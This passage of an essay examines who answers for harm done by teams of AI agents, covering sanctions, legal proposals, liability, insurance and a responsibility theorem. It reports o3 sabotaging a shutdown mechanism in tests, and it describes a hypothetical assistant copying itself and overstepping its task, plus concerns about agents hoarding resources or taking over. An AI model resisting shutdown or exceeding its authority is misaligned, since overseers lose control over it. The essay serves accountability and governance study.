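The stronger instructions gain 2.1 soups if the team contains a Disruptor and lose 3 if nobody is misbehaving. Roughly, then, they are worth using only if the chance of a Disruptor is above 3/5.1, or about 59 per cent, and few operators would run a team they distrusted that much. This threshold comes from a fast game in which talking uses up time. It might be much lower for agents that spend hours on a program and can pause to review one another's work. Heo and colleagues found the same order of difficulty among the three kinds of misbehaviour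 when they tested other GPT models, Gemini and Qwen, but the loss from vigilance may depend more on the wording of the instructions.

Heo and colleagues suggest monitoring the work itself, such as ingredients piling up or output slowing, without adding more conversation. The operator of an agent team is well placed to do this, because software can record every message and action. Miceli's model implies that punishing a whole group is least useful when investigation is cheap, as it often is here. The records would show that Player 2 put the tomatoes on the wrong table. To work out how many soups the team lost through that mistake, the operator would still have to replay the game without it, probably several times.

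## Who should answer for what a team of AI agents does?

The records of the kitchen game would let an operator trace a failure to one agent, but the operator would still have to decide what to do about it. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system cannot have duties or deserve blame, only the later effects of punishing an agent can justify doing so. The operator therefore has to ask whose conduct the punishment would change.

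| Sanction | What happens to the agent | Whose later conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Every later copy of the model, but not copies that other people have already downloaded |
| Narrower permissions | It can no longer spend money, say, or open certain files | That agent's, whatever its goals |
| Loss of funds | It has less to spend on its task | The agent's, if it knows of the threat and plans around it, and the owner's, if the money was his |
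| Shutdown | It stops running | Nobody's, if the operator starts an identical copy |
| Cost to the operator | Nothing | The operator's, when she next chooses, instructs and supervises agents |

Retraining an agent or narrowing its permissions works like a repair, whether or not the agent anticipates it. A fine or a shutdown can also deter an agent, but only if the agent adjusts its plans in response to the threat. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that capable agents do. An agent already looks for another route when a tool fails or a method takes too long, so it should also avoid a plan that a fine makes costly.

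The argument is plausible for a single task, as long as somebody tells the agent about the fine. The evidence is thin. The three scholars built a website where readers can change the legal penalties and watch language models respond, but those penalties, like the payoffs in the public-goods games, are only words in a prompt.

In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down the machine rather than the model. Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers also told them that the computer held their only copy. The prospect of shutdown evidently affects how some models act, but the tests did not examine whether threatening a model with shutdown makes it behave better beforehand.

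### Which agent did it?

Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to survey nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his traffic has been passing through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the route.

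Even counting the agents in the story is hard. The assistant and its copies could be one agent, because they run on the same weights, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Agents from different companies may have worked so closely together that they count as one. An agent can also change gradually, as its developer updates the weights and its operator rewrites its instructions, until it is unclear whether the agent that did the harm still exists.

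The number of agents matters because a sanction has to reach the entity whose behaviour it is meant to change. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If the authorities blame Anna for whatever either twin does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences, and the authorities can deter the pair only by punishing both. A Brazilian court faced a milder version of this problem when a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins had fathered a child and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

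By this reasoning, shutting down all the copies would punish a group only if they were separate agents. Knowing that they share weights isn't enough to tell, because two copies of one model may compete if one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, while agents built on different models may pursue the same goal. An observer can't easily tell from behaviour either, because agents with different goals can act alike.

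An operator can also escape a bad record easily by restarting the same agent under a new name. And if she assembled the team for one task, there may be no team left to sanction. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that an agent should need a registered cryptographic identity, tied to its owner's verified legal identity, before it can trade with other agents. Any agents it creates would also be linked to that owner. Counting agents would then matter less, because a new name would still lead to the same owner.

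### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues want the law to recognise a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would be its registered owners, but AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

The AI system in charge would hold a secret digital key and use it to issue limited credentials to other agents. One credential might let an agent read network settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check each credential against a public register. The law would treat anything done with a valid credential as the company's act, so the company could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority. In the internet story, investigators could use the credential behind the illegal route to identify the company and then its owner.

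The proposal is also meant to remove the need to count agents. If a court takes the company's money, the agents running it have less to spend on their task, including the computing power they run on. So the agent with the key has reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and to check on the rest. Companies whose agents work against one another would run out of money and close.

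This proposal applies Levinson's case for collective sanctions to software. An agent that can immediately cancel a credential has more power over its colleagues than a warehouse worker has over Tom. But the agent must also be able to recognise which colleague is causing the harm, and the agents in the kitchen often could not do so when the harm appeared later.

Arbel and colleagues say they need only assume that agents act in ways that tend to bring about particular results, whether or not the agents feel anything. This is their reply to some readers who will object that they treat software as though it had desires and fears.

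Another worry is that an agent might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop behaving well, and that a company would help it gather resources. One answer is that courts can watch and confiscate property held openly, and that an agent with a lawful way to get resources has less to gain by breaking the rules. This seems right for an agent whose goals are compatible with the law. It is less reassuring when the agent's goals are not, because the agent might gather resources lawfully until it was powerful enough to break the rules.

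The remaining objection is that companies run by AI could gradually take over the economy and leave humans powerless. Arbel and colleagues point out that someone will receive the profits of automation in any case, and that governments could tax these companies and redistribute the money. But that assumes voters would keep enough power to make governments do so, and the objection is that they might not.

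A more practical difficulty, raised in a footnote to the article, is that an owner whose aims differ from those of his agents could take the company's money as dividends and close it. Agents that expect this have less to lose from a fine, since the money might never have served their goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let successful agents spend some of the company's money as they choose, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, the fine mainly influences the owner, as it already would under ordinary company law.

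They also expect too few people to adopt the scheme voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer would prefer not to check. They therefore want the law eventually to require agents that deal with the public to carry credentials, and to require businesses to check them.

### Who should pay?

Suppose a lettings agency uses a team of five AI agents to collect rent, and they take £100,000 from the accounts of people who are not its tenants. One company developed the model, another supplied the payment software, and the agency gave the agents their instructions.

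#### The team as a unit

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think the law could treat a group of agents like a firm, which is liable as a single entity. The people who lost money would then not have to work out which agent made the mistake. The comparison is imperfect, because employees remain liable for their own wrongs alongside the employer, as Arbel and colleagues point out. A firm also has money and usually outlasts any one job. Five agents assembled for a rent run have no money or lasting existence unless somebody provides them, and whoever puts up the money will bear the loss.

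#### Whoever could best have prevented it

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt analyses the problem using the law and economics of acting on somebody else's behalf. On this approach, liability belongs with whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. That might be the agency if it gave every agent unlimited access to payments, or the software supplier if its product never asked for confirmation. This answers the objection that collective sanctions often fall on people who could not have prevented the harm. But a court has to identify the right party, and each of the three companies will blame the other two.

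Sometimes no human could have prevented the harm by taking reasonable precautions. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent with a shop assistant who commits a murder that his employer could not have foreseen. Punishing the employer would not prevent another such murder, so the law must also be able to act against the assistant. They think the same will hold for agents.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to excuse operators too quickly. In negligence law, a person is liable only if she could have foreseen the kind of harm, but she need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and taken actions that nobody could undo, so an operator should expect that kind of harm even if she can't predict the particular mistake. She can also keep an agent away from payments altogether, which the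 shop cannot do with its staff.

Courts have begun to reject the idea that the software is to blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal dismissed Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year an American judge allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, acted as the agent of the employers who used it. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents, alleging that OpenAI developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. The case may clarify what developers owe the public. Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the party responsible for the agent directing a swarm should be liable even without fault.

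#### Money set aside in advance

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, borrow an idea from Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and the owner's liability for the slave's dealings was limited to the fund's value. They suggest a digital version, in which an agent must have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do.

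The fund must be large enough to make precautions worthwhile for the owner. Suppose the lettings agency's mistake has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, and having a person approve each new account would prevent it at a cost of £2,000 a year. The expected loss without approval is £5,000 a year, so the check is worth having. But if the team is a separate company with only £20,000 in it, the owner's expected loss is £1,000, and he saves money by skipping the check. He has a financial reason to pay for it only if he has at least £40,000 at stake. In general, the fund must be at least the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in the chance of harm.

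Arbel and colleagues would let owners keep limited liability, which makes it likely that some companies won't have enough money to cover the harm their AI agents cause. They answer that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they put too little money into a company. Setting a minimum amount in advance would be more predictable.

Insurance gives the owner a better incentive without tying up £40,000. An insurer covering the whole £100,000 would have to charge about £5,000 for a team without the check and almost nothing for a team with it. The owner then saves £3,000 a year by paying for the check, provided the insurer can verify that he does. Tomašev and colleagues expect insurers to go further and refuse cover to agents without adequate controls.

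They also propose that an agent deposit a bond before taking on a risky task. If an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. Either recipient would profit from a finding of fault, as Rasmusen's outsider profits when a team fails, so neither should choose or pay the overseer.

#### An agent without an owner

None of this helps if nobody can find the owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest under maritime law and sell to pay for the damage it caused, even if the owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. A court might likewise seize an agent's money or software, or cut off its access to networks and computing power.

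The comparison with ships works well for compensation but less well for deterrence. Arresting a ship pays the victims and gives the owner a strong reason to appear in court, but it does not make the ship more careful. If an agent has no owner, a court can still pay the victims from whatever the agent holds and stop it from doing more damage, but there may be nobody to deter. This is a reason to require the capital or insurance before the agent starts work.

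### Can responsibility always be shared out?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical reason to doubt it. They prove that, in their model, some groups of people and AI agents are so autonomous that no division of responsibility can obey all four of these rules:

- Nobody bears a share unless their own action affected the outcome.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome when they acted.
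- At least one participant's share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and agents respond to one another. In one example, a diagnostic agent informs an agent that recommends treatment, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and her response goes back to the diagnostic agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The diagnostic agent's autonomy is 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.26, and the treatment agent's is 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.18.

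Let A be the lowest autonomy of any agent in the loop. Under the model, nobody in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − A, so the foresight rule limits each member's share to 1 − A. The shares of n members can therefore add up to at most n(1 − A), which reaches 100 per cent only if A is no higher than 1 − 1/n. For a loop of three, that limit is about 0.67, and the hospital's A is well below it. In another of their examples, a financial trading system, A starts at 0.62. If it rises to 0.70, the three members' shares can add up to only 3 × 0.30, or 90 per cent, and the other 10 per cent cannot be assigned to anyone.

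The proof assumes that each agent's behaviour is roughly a mixture of doing what a human would approve and acting on its own, and that the loop settles into one stable pattern. It also assumes that anyone who influences the outcome can foresee it to some extent, and that anyone who can foresee it has some influence on it. The theorem applies only to loops containing both humans and agents, so it does not cover a person who gives a team of agents a task and sees only the finished work, however autonomous the agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and all of them behaved as predicted. This checks that the model is consistent, but does not show that real teams resemble it.

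The theorem's contradiction depends on the foresight rule, which is much stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. Suppose a driver runs a red light when the chance of hitting a cyclist is 1 per cent, and he hits one. Taken literally, the rule limits his share of the responsibility to 1 per cent, although no AI is involved and nobody else did anything wrong. Under the test that Blycha and colleagues describe, it would matter only whether this kind of accident was foreseeable, which it plainly was.

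In another respect the model is too permissive, because it lets AI agents bear shares of responsibility. In a loop of one person and two agents with A at 0.5, which is below the limit, the theorem raises no obstacle. But the person can bear at most half of the responsibility, so the agents must bear the rest. If Porter and colleagues are right about AI systems, nobody is responsible for the agents' share.

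Adding members also raises the limit, to 0.9 for a loop of ten. With A at 0.85, each member can bear at most 15 per cent of the responsibility, so three members can cover at most 45 per cent, while ten could in principle cover all of it. The larger loop satisfies the formula by spreading responsibility thinly, which is what Thompson objected to in the problem of many hands.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They also mention joint and several liability, under which each defendant can be liable for all of a shared harm. Their result is therefore an argument against insisting on a neat division of responsibility among individuals, and it does not rule out making the lettings agency repay the £100,000.

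### Which lessons carry over from human groups?

#### Name one responsible party

Li and Schnedler's named member does the work because she has a bonus to lose and can get her colleagues to help. An agent that directs other agents and controls their credentials arguably has more control over them than a human leader has over a team. But it has no bonus to lose, so the argument for naming somebody applies most directly to a person or a firm, such as the registered owner. That person or firm also needs the power to stop the team, because without it they could not have had a duty to prevent what the team did.

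For human operators, this lesson rests on a theoretical model of people at work, and extending it to an agent in charge of other agents is an inference. The kitchen experiment comes close to testing that extension, but every agent in half of the teams was told to work out who was responsible, which is different from putting one agent in charge of the result. An operator could test this cheaply by running the same tasks with and without one agent assigned to check the finished work.

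#### Penalise only those who can prevent the harm

Part of this has been tested on agents. The kitchen teams could not change what Player 2 did, so a penalty on all four agents would have fallen on three that had no way to avoid it, though the experiment did not include such a penalty. A shared training reward is closer to a group penalty, because a bad result lowers the reward of agents that did nothing wrong. Sunehag and colleagues' lazy agent shows the danger, because it learned from the shared reward to do nothing when it might have become useful.

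Applying the lesson to companies is an inference. If an operator builds a team from five suppliers' agents, fining all five suppliers would punish four that could not see what the fifth's agent was doing. The operator chose the agents, set their permissions and could see all of them at work, so she is usually the better target.

#### Keep records that show who did what

This lesson depends least on what agents are like, because a record is useful whether or not an agent responds to threats. Tomašev and colleagues recommend logs in which each entry is mathematically tied to the one before, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. They also recommend that the logs include the agents' instructions and tool use as well as their results. The operator has to give each copy of an agent its own credential beforehand, because if seventeen copies share one, the log shows that the team acted but not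 which copy did.

Keeping detailed records of agents also avoids most of the privacy problem that led Microsoft to hide figures for small teams, although the logs may contain messages from customers and staff.

Even a perfect log would not be enough to divide the responsibility, because it might not show whether the payment would have gone out without another agent's mistaken advice. Tomašev and colleagues expect that assigning credit will be very difficult in systems with many agents.

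The claim that better records would make operators more careful is also an inference. Arbel and colleagues note that anyone who might be liable for an agent would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. An operator who keeps her own logs therefore has a reason to keep poor ones. Legislators could reverse that incentive by presuming that an operator whose records are missing was at fault.
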